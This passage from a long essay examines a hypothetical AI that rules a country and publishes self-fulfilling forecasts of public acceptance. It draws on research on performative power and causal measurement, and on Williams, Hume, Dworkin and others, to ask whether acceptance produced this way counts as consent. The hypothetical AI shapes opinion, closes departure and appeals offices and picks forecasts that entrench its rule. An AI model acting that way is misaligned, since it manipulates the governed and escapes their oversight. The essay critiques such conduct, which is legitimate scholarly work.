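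An auditor who did sort people by their exact forecasts would find a two-point gap, with the slightly higher forecast followed by lower acceptance. She could correctly infer that the forecasts influence people, but she might also infer that the influence is small and that people defy the forecasts. In fact, the AI can move acceptance by 98 points, and people follow the forecasts almost exactly.

### How much the forecast changed

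The steady and responsive countries differ in the gap between acceptance with the forecast and baseline acceptance. This gap is zero in the steady country and 60 − 30 = 30 points in the responsive one, or half of the acceptance that the AI reports there.

Suppose 30 percent of citizens would accept the AI's authority without the forecast, and 60 percent accept it with the forecast. These figures don't identify who accepts because of the forecast, since a survey can record only one of the two answers each citizen would give. If the forecast put nobody off, it won over exactly 30 percent of the population. At the other extreme, it put off all of the original 30 percent and won over 60 percent who would otherwise have refused. So somewhere between half and all of the people who accept do so because of the forecast, and the two national figures can't narrow that range.

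Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that counts changes in both directions. They designed it for digital platforms, to express how far a firm can move the people who use its service. Let *z*₀(*u*) be 1 if person *u* would accept without a forecast and 0 if she would refuse, and let *z*ₚ(*u*) be her answer after a forecast of *p*. For an AI whose only available actions are publishing forecasts, performative power is

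*P* = the maximum, over all forecasts *p*, of the average of |*z*ₚ(*u*) − *z*₀(*u*)| across the population.

The average is the share of people whose answer the forecast changes. In the responsive country, if no forecast moves anyone from acceptance to refusal, that share is *R*(*p*) − 0.3 = 0.5*p*. It is largest when the AI forecasts that everyone will accept, so the AI's performative power is 0.5. The correct forecast of 60 percent changes the answers of 30 percent of the population. If forecasts also move some people from acceptance to refusal, the correct forecast could change the answers of up to 90 percent. A forecast of 80 percent could change everyone's answer if the 70 percent who then accept are exactly the people who would otherwise have refused. The AI's performative power could therefore be as high as 1. If a forecast moved a fifth of the country from refusal to acceptance and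 another fifth from acceptance to refusal, the survey result would stay the same, but the AI's performative power would be at least 0.4.

If the AI's performative power were zero, its argument from the survey would be sound, because no forecast could have changed anyone's answer. But high power doesn't show that the AI has used it. An AI that published nothing in the responsive country would still have a performative power of 0.5, even though it had produced none of the 30 percent acceptance. The measure also depends on which actions it covers, so an AI that can close appeals offices as well as publish figures has performative power at least as high as if it could only publish figures.

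In the market model that Hardt and colleagues analyse, a firm has the most performative power when it is a monopoly and can tailor its decisions to each person. Outside options reduce that power, and two firms with interchangeable services are enough to bring it to zero. A government with no rival and no departure office is close to the monopoly case.

Performative power is defined as a maximum over possible actions, so an investigator can get a lower bound by measuring the effect of just one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner sketch such an estimate for Google's influence over a price-comparison site. In online experiments, moving a search result down from the top position cut its clicks by as much as 66 percent, and they assume a fifth less, about 53 percent, as a cautious average. If 80 percent of the site's visits from search engines come through Google, and the site appears in the top two results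 for 70 percent of those, Google can influence about 30 percent of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). The calculation treats each user's clicks as independent of everyone else's. That seems reasonable for shoppers, who don't see one another's clicks, but not for people deciding whether to go along with a government.

### When records can reveal a forecast's effect

Suppose an auditor has complete records of what the AI knew about each person, what it forecast for them and what they did. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when such records are enough to work out how people would have responded to different forecasts. They generally aren't enough, because an ordinary model gives the same forecast to everyone with the same characteristics.

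For example, the AI might score each citizen from 0 to 1 for past cooperation with officials and tell them that this score is their chance of accepting. Later, 40 percent of the people with a score of 0.4 accept, 70 percent of those with 0.7, and so on. The scores may measure real attitudes, and the forecasts had no effect. Or past cooperation may be irrelevant, and people did what the AI told them to expect. Or each may account for half of the pattern. All three explanations fit the records equally well, however many people the records cover, because nobody with a score of 0.4 ever received a forecast of 0.7.

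The paper identifies three circumstances in which the records can show whether the forecast found acceptance or produced it. In one, the AI adds random noise to its forecasts, so some people with the same score receive different forecasts, and comparing their answers shows the forecast's effect.

A cutoff can also help tell the two apart. If the AI sends a letter saying that it expects acceptance to everyone with a score of at least 0.5, people with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost alike except that only the second group gets the letter. A jump in acceptance at 0.5 is then probably due to the letter. But this measures the letter's effect only on people near the cutoff. Extending the result to someone with a score of 0.1 requires assuming that the letter has the same effect on everybody.

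The remaining possibility is that the forecasts follow a more complicated pattern than people's own attitudes do. Suppose that without forecasts, acceptance would rise in a straight line with the score, and that the AI's forecast is the square of the score. Any curve in the observed acceptance must then come from the forecasts. The weak point is that the auditor has to assume the straight line, because everyone in the records received a forecast.

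Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census data to which they had added simulated reactions. When the forecasts were a fixed linear function of people's characteristics, a model trained on 200,000 records attributed the entire outcome to the forecasts. It predicted the response to new forecasts worse than a model without forecasts as an input. An auditor could therefore blame the AI for acceptance that already existed. Adding even a little noise to the forecasts removed the problem.

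Found acceptance is hardest to tell from produced acceptance when the AI publishes a single national forecast, because everyone receives the same figure and an auditor cannot compare people who saw different forecasts in the same year. If the AI just republishes the latest survey result as its forecast, there is also no random variation between years for the auditor to use. Hardt's method of recovering the feedback from early rounds of retraining helps only if the auditor has data from before the forecast settled, and only if opinion was not changing for other reasons at the time.

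### How large an experiment would have to be

An auditor with the power to experiment could hand out forecasts at random. *Actions Have Consequences* develops this into a test. Each person receives one of two predictions by the toss of a coin, and the researchers compare what the two groups do. If a share *a* of one group and a share *b* of the other accept, the estimated number of people needed in each group, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is

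*N* = 3.841 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²].

Detecting an effect as large as the one in the responsive country, 60 percent against 30, would take only 22 people per group. Detecting a difference between 60 and 55 percent would take about 750, and between 60 and 59 percent about 18,500. These numbers are somewhat optimistic, because with groups of that size the expected result is right at the threshold of significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Doubling the groups would raise the chance of detecting it to roughly 80 percent.

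The paper uses the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with a given number of samples. It illustrates them with data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some of its recommended clothes at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section, but so slightly that samples of 100,000 revealed the effect only 52 percent of the time.

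Another reason a null result is hard to interpret is that the test compares averages. If a forecast of acceptance won over villagers and put off the same number of city dwellers, the test would find nothing. So although the test can show that forecasts influence people, a null result doesn't rule that influence out.

### People who hear about it from others

All these methods assume that each person responds only to the forecast they receive. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption interference. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of an economic development programme that helps a few fishermen but might lead to overfishing and smaller catches for everyone if extended to all of them. Kehrenberg and colleagues make a similar point about satellite navigation, where a driver's travel time depends on the routes suggested to other drivers.

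Acceptance of a ruler probably involves a good deal of interference, which can make a large effect look small. Suppose hearing the AI's forecast of 60 percent directly raises a person's chance of accepting by 6 points, and each extra point of acceptance in the country raises everyone's chance by 0.8 points, whether or not they heard the forecast. The table shows what happens if the AI shares the forecast with only some of the population.

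| Share of people who hear the forecast | Acceptance among those who hear it | Acceptance among those who don't | Acceptance in the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 38.4% | 32.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 48% | 42% | 45% |
| 100% | 60% | – | 60% |

Every experiment inside this country finds an effect of 6 points, but telling everyone has an effect of 30 points. The experiments miss the difference because people who hear the forecast influence people who don't, and comparing the two groups subtracts that influence out. A larger sample would only make the 6-point estimate more precise. If people reacted against one another, as in the fishing example, the experiment could exaggerate the effect.

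Basse and Airoldi (2017), in *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing*, prove limits on what an experiment can estimate when people may influence one another in any way. If the experiment can never treat everyone or no one, there is no unbiased estimate of the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. If the experimenter tosses a separate coin for each person, an unbiased estimate exists, but leaving aside outside information, it is zero unless all the coins agree, and then it is enormous. With 20 people, the coins all agree about once in 524,000 experiments. They also show that however many people take part, every estimation method has a large typical error for some population, at least 35 percentage points for a quantity between 0 and 1.

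That is a worst case, and real influence has some structure. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) shows that the standard estimates still converge on a meaningful quantity if interference is small enough on average, even when nobody knows who influences whom. That quantity is the average effect of treating one person, given whatever happens to the others. In the table, 6 points would be the correct value for this effect, but it would not answer the original question.

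To recover the 30 points, the auditor has to assume something about how influence spreads. *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure* (2022) reviews the assumptions that researchers have proposed and notes that earlier methods all need a map of who influences whom, which is often unavailable. Comparing isolated groups is simpler. If the country in the table had two similar islands with no contact between them, and the AI told the forecast to 10 percent of people on one and 50 percent on the other, acceptance would be 33 and 45 percent. A straight line through these points gives 30 percent when nobody hears the forecast and 60 percent when everybody does. Both figures are right only because acceptance in this example rises in proportion to the share of people told, which might not be true of a national forecast. If people go along because they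 know that everyone else has seen the same number, telling half an island won't have half the effect of telling all of it.

### A control group that already knows

Even on an isolated island, people who don't receive this year's forecast may remember last year's, or know that the AI has made a new one and guess its result. Their views are then a poor guide to what people would think if the AI had never made a forecast.

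Research on Vladimir Putin's popularity shows how much this can matter. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment included in four surveys in Russia in 2020 and 2021, when 60 to 70 percent of people said they supported him. That was a clear majority but well below the 80 percent or more who had supported him in the years after the annexation of Crimea, so the researchers could truthfully present the same figure as high or low. Some respondents read that a strong and stable majority supported Putin. Others read that many people supported him but his rating was lower than in recent years. A control group read neither statement.

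The unflattering description reduced support for Putin by 6 to 11 points. The flattering one had no statistically significant effect in any of the surveys, probably because the control group already believed he was popular after two decades of hearing so. If that's right, the lack of effect doesn't show that his reputation for popularity did nothing for his support, and the drop after the unflattering description is a better indication of how much support depended on that belief. The drop still doesn't measure baseline acceptance, because respondents learned that his rating had fallen, which might put people off more than having no information would.

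Buckley and colleagues also checked whether people's opinions had changed or only their answers. In one survey, they showed some respondents a list of foreign politicians and others the same list with the president of Russia added, and asked only how many of the people on the list they supported. The difference between the two averages estimates support for the president without anyone revealing their own view. The unflattering description reduced support by this measure too, which suggests that the change was largely sincere. An auditor of a ruling AI would need a method like this, because an experiment that relies on direct survey answers can't distinguish a forecast that changes people's opinions from one that makes them more careful about what they say.

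### No second country

The country has no equivalent of a medical trial's untreated patients, because everyone in it lives under the AI. Any country the AI doesn't rule will differ in its history, wealth and politics. Comparing the same people before and after the forecast avoids those differences but mixes the forecast's effect with everything else that happened in between, including whatever the AI did well or badly.

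The AI could state its own baseline by forecasting that 60 percent will accept if it publishes a forecast and that 58 percent would have accepted if it hadn't. Boeken and colleagues distinguish two ways such a conditional forecast can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about the conditions that can arise once it has been made, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the conditions that can't. If the AI always publishes, a survey can test the 60 percent figure but never the 58 percent baseline. The AI could therefore have an excellent record on everything anyone has been able to check and still be wrong about the baseline by 28 points. The baseline becomes testable only if there is a real chance that the AI won't publish.

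### Three baselines

Silence could still mean that the AI keeps its forecast to itself but goes on closing offices because of it, that it neither publishes the forecast nor acts on it, or that it is not in power at all. The figures in this table are invented, but there is no reason to expect the same figure in all three cases.

| Situation | People who accept | Difference from 60% |
|---|---|---|
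| The AI publishes its forecast and acts on it | 60% | – |
| It acts on the forecast but doesn't publish it | 50% | 10 points |
| It neither publishes the forecast nor acts on it | 40% | 20 points |
| It is not in power | 25% | 35 points |

The 10 points are the effect of the announcement, and the 20 points are the effect of the forecast as a whole. The 40 percent is baseline acceptance in the usual sense. The 35 points are the effect of the AI's rule, including the offices it closed and any hospitals it improved. The AI could truthfully report the 10 points to make its influence look small, and an opponent could truthfully report the 35 to make it look large.

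Erasing some announcements at random, as with a counterfactual oracle, would let an auditor measure the 50 percent at best, because the AI may already have acted on the forecast. Even then, the effects of earlier forecasts must have worn off, which could take years if people are slow to reconsider their views.

To learn about the 40 percent, the auditor would have to see what happens when the AI makes its forecast but leaves things as they were. Reopening the departure office in the first of the two identical districts would reveal the 400 people who wanted to go, but not how the other 600 would have felt if the office had never closed. If the AI would have closed the offices regardless of its forecast, acceptance without the forecast would be 50 percent, not 40, and the forecast would account for only 10 of the 60 points.

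The 25 percent is the hardest to estimate, because it concerns how willing people would be to live under the AI if it weren't already governing them. Once it governs, nobody in the country can report that from experience. The closest evidence is a survey from before it took power. But such a survey would have asked people to guess how they would feel about a kind of government none of them had seen, and Laurin found with bottle bans and a presidential inauguration that people can come to view a change more favorably within days of its taking effect.

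## Whether acceptance produced by a forecast can count as consent

Suppose an auditor has solved the measurement problems and finds that 40 percent of people would have accepted the AI's authority without its forecast, that 60 percent accept it with the forecast, and that the forecast led nobody to reject it. The AI argues that the additional 20 percent count as much as the 40, because someone who changed their mind last year is now as willing to live under its rule as someone who would have accepted it anyway. A critic answers that a ruler can't justify its power by pointing to acceptance it used that power to win.

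The critic's argument has four premises:

1. The AI cites people's acceptance to justify its power over them.
2. Acceptance does not justify a power that produced it.
3. Publishing the forecast and acting on it are uses of the AI's power.
4. Those uses produced the acceptance of 20 percent of the country.

If all four are true, the AI can't use that 20 percent to justify its rule. It could still cite the 40 percent, or defend its rule in some other way, perhaps by pointing to well-run hospitals. But if it relied only on the hospitals, it would be giving up the claim that people's acceptance justifies its power, and its survey would no longer matter.

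### Why produced acceptance seems not to count

The idea that acceptance can't justify a power that produced it comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. His *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) starts from the axiom that might does not imply right. A state that coerces people and also tells them they would be wrong to fight back owes each of them a justification beyond its own strength. Sparta enslaved the Helots and openly treated them as enemies, without claiming that they would be wrong to resist, so Williams regards its treatment of them as a kind of internal warfare. An AI that tells people they ought to obey it claims authority, so it owes them a justification.

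Williams points out that people's acceptance of a justification is not enough to make it succeed, because coercive power can drill them into accepting it. Under what he calls the critical theory principle, acceptance does not count if the coercive power being justified produced it.

If a ruler put a drug in the water supply that made everyone approve of its rule, the ruler would have no better right to govern than before. If acceptance justified power even when the ruler had produced it, any ruler strong enough to produce it would have a right to rule, so might would indirectly imply right.

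Williams is concerned with people who accept a justification, but the AI's survey doesn't record whether they do. The farmer who registered his land with the AI because no other registry worked may think the AI has no right to govern him. If so, he hasn't accepted a justification, and there is no need to ask what caused him to accept one.

### Beliefs that survive knowing their cause

Taken literally, the critic's second premise implies that no government could claim anyone's consent, because it disqualifies any belief that power has influenced. Democratic governments compel children to attend schools, which teach them that elections are a fair way to choose a government. If an AI uses its power to shorten hospital queues, some people will accept its authority because the queues are shorter. Williams himself thought that our convictions are largely products of earlier history and of an obscure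 mixture of beliefs, passions and interests.

Williams had suggested a narrower test in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness*. According to Aytac's *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (2021), Williams held that if someone learns that she accepts a moral claim solely because somebody's power made her accept it, she has no reason to go on accepting it. He imagines disadvantaged people whose instructors have taught them that their society is just. The instructors owe their authority to that society, so the people ask whether they have any independent way to judge if the instructors can be trusted. If they don't, their reasons for accepting the society are circular.

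A pupil in a democracy can learn that a state school taught her to believe in elections and still keep that belief, because she has also seen governments lose elections and leave office. A patient can learn that the AI used its power to shorten the queue and still approve of the AI, because the queue really is shorter. He might change his mind if he learned that the AI's clinic was better than the ministry's only because the AI had hired away the ministry's doctors.

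The test also helps with people who were moved by the forecast itself. Suppose the teacher stopped arguing because she thought that seven in ten of her neighbours must have seen something good in the AI. She then learns that many of them had reasoned the same way from the same announcement. They had seen nothing she had missed, so she no longer has her reason for accepting the AI.

Keeping a belief after learning its cause is not enough, though. A person the AI has thoroughly indoctrinated may learn how it happened and be grateful, just as the convert to conspiracy theories in Carroll and colleagues' example wants to keep seeing them. The belief also needs some support that doesn't depend on trusting the AI.

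We should examine the belief that the AI has a right to rule, which is separate from the decision to comply. A villager who complies only because he expects everyone else to will keep complying after he learns that a forecast created this expectation, because the others still comply and resisting alone is still dangerous. That gives him a good reason to comply, but no reason to think that the AI has authority over him.

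An auditor could try the test on people by telling a random sample how the forecast had changed acceptance and then surveying them again. Some might withdraw their acceptance only because the news annoyed them, so the results would need careful interpretation. People could apply the test to themselves only if they were free to find out what the AI had done. Williams similarly values free speech because citizens need to know whether their state is meeting the demand for a justification.

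### Influence without domination

Ugur Aytac argues that the critical theory principle fits poorly with the rest of Williams's theory. Williams was a political realist who tried to derive standards for politics from the nature of politics instead of from a morality that comes before it. He relied above all on the difference between ruling people and merely dominating them. Some critics think he brought in moral claims anyway, and Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends him against them. Aytac objects instead that the principle detects circular reasoning, which can occur without anyone being dominated.

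In Aytac's example, a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders. This gives the other group, the insiders, a sense of shared identity with the ruler, and they accept the ruler's claim to power only because of it. Williams's principle excludes their acceptance because the ruler's coercion produced it, even though the ruler coerced only the outsiders. Aytac compares the insiders to a woman who hears that a police officer has arrested an attacker. She starts going out at night and becomes careless about other dangers. The officer's power has influenced her beliefs, but nobody has coerced her.

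Aytac would therefore exclude acceptance only if the ruler's power was its sole cause and the ruler exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question. This test would still exclude acceptance produced by compulsory indoctrination in schools or by censorship, which coerces editors directly and deprives readers of the information they need to make up their minds.

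This revision would change whether acceptance counts for some of the people an AI governs. Suppose the AI openly closes the departure office in one district, and nobody leaves. People in the next district, where the office is open, see their neighbours staying and conclude, without thinking much about the closure, that the AI must govern well. Their acceptance does not count under Williams's principle, but it may under Aytac's version, because the AI hid nothing from them and used force only on their neighbours.

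Aytac may be right that the AI does not dominate the people in the second district, but their acceptance still seems a poor basis for a right to rule them. They are wrong about why their neighbours stayed, and the AI's own closure caused the mistake. Aytac's objection is a problem for Williams's attempt to do without prior moral principles, but less so for the AI's critic, who can use a moral premise.

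### Is a forecast a use of power?

When the AI closes an appeals office or moves a health budget because of a forecast, it is using power, whether or not anyone hears the forecast. The AI could object that a forecast is only speech, since it threatens nobody and polling firms publish similar figures every week, but this defence covers only the announcement.

The announcement alone is a harder case, because Williams wrote about coercive power and an announcement need not coerce anyone. However, the drug in the water supply doesn't work by threats either. The AI's argument is circular because the AI uses its position as ruler to win the acceptance that it then cites as its right to that position. A manager who tells her staff she expects them all to volunteer on Saturday has made a forecast without threatening anyone, but few of them would treat it like a forecast from a colleague.

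One way to judge whether such acceptance is consent is to ask whether the forecast would have had the same effect coming from someone without power. If just as many people would have accepted the AI's authority after an opposition newspaper published the same figure with the same evidence, the AI's power contributed little. If people respond because the figure is official, because they have heard no other figure, or because they think the AI will remember who doubted it, the AI's power accounts for much of the effect. An experiment could test this by telling some people that a forecast came from the AI and others that the same forecast came from an independent pollster.

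Speech also looks more like an exercise of power when the speaker could truthfully have said something else. An AI that knew either a 10 or a 90 percent forecast would come true if announced, and chose 90, can't defend itself by saying it only told people the truth. But if only one forecast would come true, rival forecasters publish freely and the AI explains how it reached its figure, its announcement is close to ordinary political speech. The critic's argument then fails unless the AI also acted on the forecast.

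### When the forecast is only part of the cause

Even if the forecast was a use of power, it may be only one cause of a person's acceptance. Suppose a nurse was already leaning towards accepting the AI because it allocates hospital beds fairly, but would have refused without the forecast. The auditor counts her among the 20 percent. But the forecast was not her sole reason, so Williams's test doesn't exclude her. It seems fairest to ask what she would think if she knew how the forecast had influenced her. If the fair allocation of beds would now be enough for her to accept the AI, her acceptance can count as consent, even though it began with the forecast.

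Williams thought that legitimacy was a matter of degree and that a sharp division between legitimate and illegitimate states was artificial. On this view, the critic's argument is a minor problem for an AI whose forecast raised acceptance by two percentage points and a serious one for an AI whose forecast doubled it.

Consent is also personal, so one person's consent does not place her neighbour under the AI's authority. Williams likewise requires a state to justify itself to each of its subjects. National percentages don't show whose answers the forecast changed, so the AI can't tell any particular person that she would have accepted its rule without the forecast.

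Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism*, about restricting people's freedom for their own good, puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. It seems reasonable to put a similar burden on the AI when it is unclear whether acceptance counts as consent, because the AI decides whether to publish its forecast and keeps the records. It could also have withheld the forecast from some districts so that other people could measure the effect.

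### Authority, money and opinion

The AI's strongest defence is that authority has always depended on people's expectations of one another. We take banknotes because we expect others to take them, and we don't consider money a fraud for that reason. When a government introduces a new currency, it announces that shops will accept the notes from 1 January, and the announcement helps to make that true. Perhaps a forecast that people will accept a new ruler helps to bring about their acceptance in the same way.

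David Hume observed in his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have nothing to support them except opinion. A tyrant is one man, and his own strength does not reach far. The rest of his power depends on what each subject thinks of him, or on "the presumed opinion of others".

Hume's *Of the Original Contract* seems to help the AI's case even more. Hume argues that almost every government on record began with conquest or usurpation, and that only time made people regard the new rulers as lawful. In his account, people consent because they think the prince already has a right to rule, not because they think their consent gives him one. If Hume is right, hardly any government has ever met a requirement that rulers not produce their own acceptance.

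But this explains how rulers come to have authority without showing that they are entitled to it. Hume himself describes a usurper who controls a population a hundred times more numerous than his supporters by preventing his enemies from learning how many they are. Even the people who carry out his orders may want him gone, but none of them knows what the others intend, so they all obey. The same thing happens in the village where 60 people would have resisted if they had expected others to join them. Hume uses the usurper to mock the idea that governments began with a contract, and he denies that people who live quietly under a usurper for ten years, while detesting him, have consented to his rule.

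Money differs from authority because a banknote doesn't give anyone a right to command. A shopkeeper has enough reason to accept a banknote if she expects other people to take it from her. The expectation that other people will obey may explain why guards lock a prisoner's door, but not why they are entitled to.

The AI can make better use of Hume's views about what does justify government. He calls consent the "best and most sacred" foundation where it exists, but thinks it has very seldom existed and that governments need some other basis. He argues that we ought to obey because society could not survive without magistrates whom people obey, and that we would gain nothing by deriving this duty from a promise, since our duty to keep promises also rests on the needs of society.

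A self-fulfilling forecast could help meet those needs. Suppose a country is close to civil war between supporters of the AI and supporters of the old government, and either side could keep the peace if everyone accepted its rule. A forecast that nearly everyone will accept the AI might end the danger by bringing about that acceptance. People would benefit from the peace and might then have a duty not to wreck it. Their acceptance would matter morally because it kept the peace, whether or not any of them had consented.

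The AI would still have to explain why it should be the one to keep the peace. Hume thought that people had a very strong obligation to obey some government, but that it was often doubtful which ruler they should obey, although he gave considerable weight to whoever was already in power. If a forecast of 10 percent acceptance would also have come true, the old government might have kept order just as well, with the support of the 90 percent who refused the AI.

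Hume also rejects the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. A poor workman who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compares him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and does not consent to the captain's rule merely by not jumping into the sea. Staying can express consent only if a person believes that the matter depends on his choice. Hume's best example of such consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. The 1,000 people left in a district with a closed departure office have therefore not consented by remaining, and opening the office would not by itself show that those who stayed had consented.

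Hume may have been too confident that deeply held opinions limit a ruler's power. He noticed that a sultan could take any subject's life but could not impose a new tax, and he thought that a magistrate's power, because it rests on opinion, could not overturn other deeply held opinions, such as religious ones. The magistrates he wrote about did not decide what every child was taught, but an AI that controlled schools and news for a generation might be able to change the opinions that would otherwise have restrained it.

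### Consent given afterwards

An AI that took power without people's consent might rely on getting it later. Dworkin describes a parent who restricts a child as making a wager that the child will eventually see that the restriction was wise, and he calls what the parent hopes for "future-oriented consent". A forecast that people will come to accept the AI resembles this wager, but it also includes a probability that they will.

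Dworkin is more cautious about adults, and looks for some prior agreement to the interference. Odysseus's crew may ignore his pleas for release because he ordered them to do so when he had them tie him to the mast. Citizens can likewise agree to a system of elected government that sometimes protects them from their own mistakes. Dworkin thinks rational people would limit such a system and require it to use the least restrictive means available. A country that had voted to let an AI rule for two years, whatever people said in the meantime, would be in roughly Odysseus's position, but a country that had only heard a forecast would have given no such prior agreement.

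Dworkin also discusses John Stuart Mill's view that nobody may sell himself into slavery, and thinks the main reason for this rule is to protect the person's freedom to make choices later. Accepting an AI's rule is much less drastic, but people who give up their land titles or their vote because of a forecast also lose some of their ability to change their minds. If they later say they are content, that is weaker evidence that they are.

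Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, noted that Dworkin had not followed up his suggestion, and made actual consent the foundation of a general account. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes Carter's conditions. The person must consent explicitly before the interference, consent afterwards, or be disposed to consent afterwards once someone asks her or gives her a relevant piece of information. The last condition would let an AI count people as consenting if they reject it only because they don't know how well it has governed. By the same reasoning, acceptance should not count as consent if it depends on people not knowing how the AI's forecast influenced them.

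Someone who interferes with a person can also manufacture her later consent, for instance by brainwashing her. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that brainwashing would equally invalidate consent given in advance, and nobody concludes from this that advance consent is worthless. Whether consent is valid depends on how it came about. If you pull a man off an unsafe bridge, he can still decide for himself whether he minds, whereas brainwashing bypasses his reason. Chwang doesn't specify which causes are legitimate in general, and Williams saw much the same difficulty in deciding what counts as "produced by" power.

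Chwang explains why gratitude is not consent. In a case borrowed from Van De Veer, a gang knocks you out, and you miss a flight whose plane later explodes. You are glad you missed it, but you may still think the gang wronged you and demand compensation. According to Chwang, consenting afterwards means not minding what the other person did, in the sense of giving up any such claim. A resident could be glad the AI was in charge during a flood and still hold that it had no right to be.

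Part of Chwang's argument is that an interference can be judged by whether the person responsible had good reason to expect consent. This seems to suit a forecaster especially well, because the AI had excellent reason to expect 90 percent of people to accept and could argue that its forecast was the justification. But you expect the man on the bridge to consent because you know that people generally want to live, whereas in the country with several true forecasts, the AI expects consent only because it knows which forecast it is about to publish. If that were enough to justify interference, anyone who could reliably change people's minds could authorise himself to interfere with them.

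Expected consent also has to be weighed against present refusal. Chwang considers Don Juan, who has sex with unwilling women because he has good reason to think that they will not mind afterwards. Chwang grants that this is rape, arguing that when something so intimate is at stake, refusal typically outweighs consent given at another time. Someone who has agreed to sell his Beatles albums has less right to change his mind. Government is not intimate in that way, but an AI that can imprison people has far more power over them than a buyer of records has over a seller. Its forecast that their objections will pass seems a poor reason to override those objections now.

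When an adult changes her mind after brainwashing, her earlier opinion presumably counts for more, but a child who grows up under the AI may never have had an earlier opinion of it. Chwang notes that ordinary upbringing also instils the values by which people later judge it, and most of us don't regard that as cheating. For these children, baseline acceptance is even less certain, and it matters more whether their education left them able to criticise the AI.

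### Wanting what is available

A person can sincerely approve of the AI because she has stopped wanting what she can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the subject of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished such adaptive preferences, which form without the person noticing why, from a deliberate decision to want less, as when a man trains himself not to envy his rich neighbours.

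Adapting to a loss can make a person's life better, but it doesn't show that she consented to the loss. If a man blinded a woman and she later came to love the radio, her contentment would not excuse him or show that she had agreed to be blinded. Likewise, a resident who no longer misses the appeals office may be happier than one who does, but she may never have agreed to its closure.

Elster suggested freedom to do otherwise as a partial safeguard. If someone wants one thing but was free to choose another, a lack of alternatives can't explain why she wants it. This is another reason for the AI to keep its departure offices open. But the safeguard doesn't help with wants shaped by years of selective news, which can form while every office stays open.

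### Four forecasts

The invented cases in this table illustrate how the same change in survey results can have very different moral significance. In each, the forecast changes the answers of 20 percent of the population.

| What the forecast does | Acceptance without it | Acceptance with it | The 20 percent who change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveys other people's good reasons | 40% | 60% | Check the reasons and agree with them |
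| Frees a majority that is already willing | 40% | 60% | Had hidden their approval from their neighbours |
| Breeds resignation | 40% | 60% | Conclude that the AI will never leave |
| Provokes refusal | 60% | 40% | Resent the AI for telling them what they will do |

To convey good reasons, the AI publishes its forecast with the arguments of judges, doctors and opposition mayors who have examined its record, and it opens that record to everyone. The forecast changes the minds of 20 percent of people, but they would have found the same arguments convincing in an opposition newspaper. Learning how they came to accept the AI gives them no reason to stop. Their acceptance can count as consent, provided that they were free to refuse and the mayors made up their own minds. If all fifty mayors had just followed the AI's previous forecast, readers could mistake the effect of that one forecast for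 fifty separate judgments.

Where a majority is already willing, 60 percent of people might think that the AI has a right to govern, but a third of them say otherwise because they are afraid of their neighbours. When they learn from the forecast that most people agree with them, they start to say what they think. The forecast has changed their answers but did not produce their opinions, so the critic's argument doesn't apply. Because every ruler would like to describe its forecasts this way, an AI that does so needs evidence from before the announcement, such as a survey designed to conceal each person's answer.

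Resignation fits the critic's argument best. In this case, 20 percent of people would restore the old government tomorrow if they thought they could, but they go along with the AI because its forecast convinced them that restoration is impossible. They have not accepted any justification of its power. Many would stop cooperating if they learned that the AI's position depended largely on people who had given up hope as they had. Some may later persuade themselves that the AI deserves to rule, and their acceptance is harder to judge. A secret vote on restoring the old government, with a real chance of success, would give them an alternative. If they still chose the AI, there would be much better reason to call their acceptance consent.

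### Refusal that a forecast provoked

In the remaining case, the forecast reduces acceptance. Without a forecast, 60 percent of people would have accepted the AI. It forecasts 90 percent, which offends a fifth of the country, and only 40 percent accept. The AI can then argue that, to be consistent, critics who disregard acceptance produced by a forecast should also disregard refusal produced by one, and credit the AI with the original 60 percent.

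The AI needs people's consent to claim authority on that basis, but people don't need a good reason to withhold it. Suppose a patient refuses an operation she would have agreed to if the surgeon hadn't been rude to her. Her reason is a bad one, and the surgeon's own behaviour caused it, but he still may not operate. He can apologise and ask again, but he can't treat the agreement she would have given as consent.

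An AI that produces acceptance and then cites it is using its power to justify its power. This objection doesn't apply when the AI provokes refusal, because it gains no justification from being refused. It lacks people's consent for as long as they refuse, even if it provoked them. But provoked refusal is a poor guide to how well the AI governs. Elster recognised that people sometimes want things because they can't have them, and such a preference may be no more thoughtful than that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An auditor who wanted people's settled opinion would do well to ask again once tempers had cooled.

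A refusal that the AI provoked does not necessarily make its earlier actions wrong. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses a person who is stopped from crossing an unsafe bridge and condemns the people who stopped him. His condemnation does not make their interference wrong, as long as they didn't know he would object, but it would make any further interference wrong. A ruling AI has less of an excuse than a passer-by at a bridge, because it claims to be good at forecasting people's reactions.

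People who refuse consent still have some duties. Someone who rejects the AI only out of annoyance should still drive on the correct side of the road, because other people's safety depends on it. Hume's argument from the needs of society would also give her some reason to pay for the hospitals while the country decides who should run them.

A rival AI could not claim power by citing a refusal that it provoked. Suppose a second AI announces that 80 percent of people will abandon the first, and enough of them panic to make this true. The first AI has lost their acceptance and can no longer cite it. But if the second AI presents their desertion as a mandate for its own rule, it is relying on attitudes that its forecast produced, so the critic's argument applies to it too.
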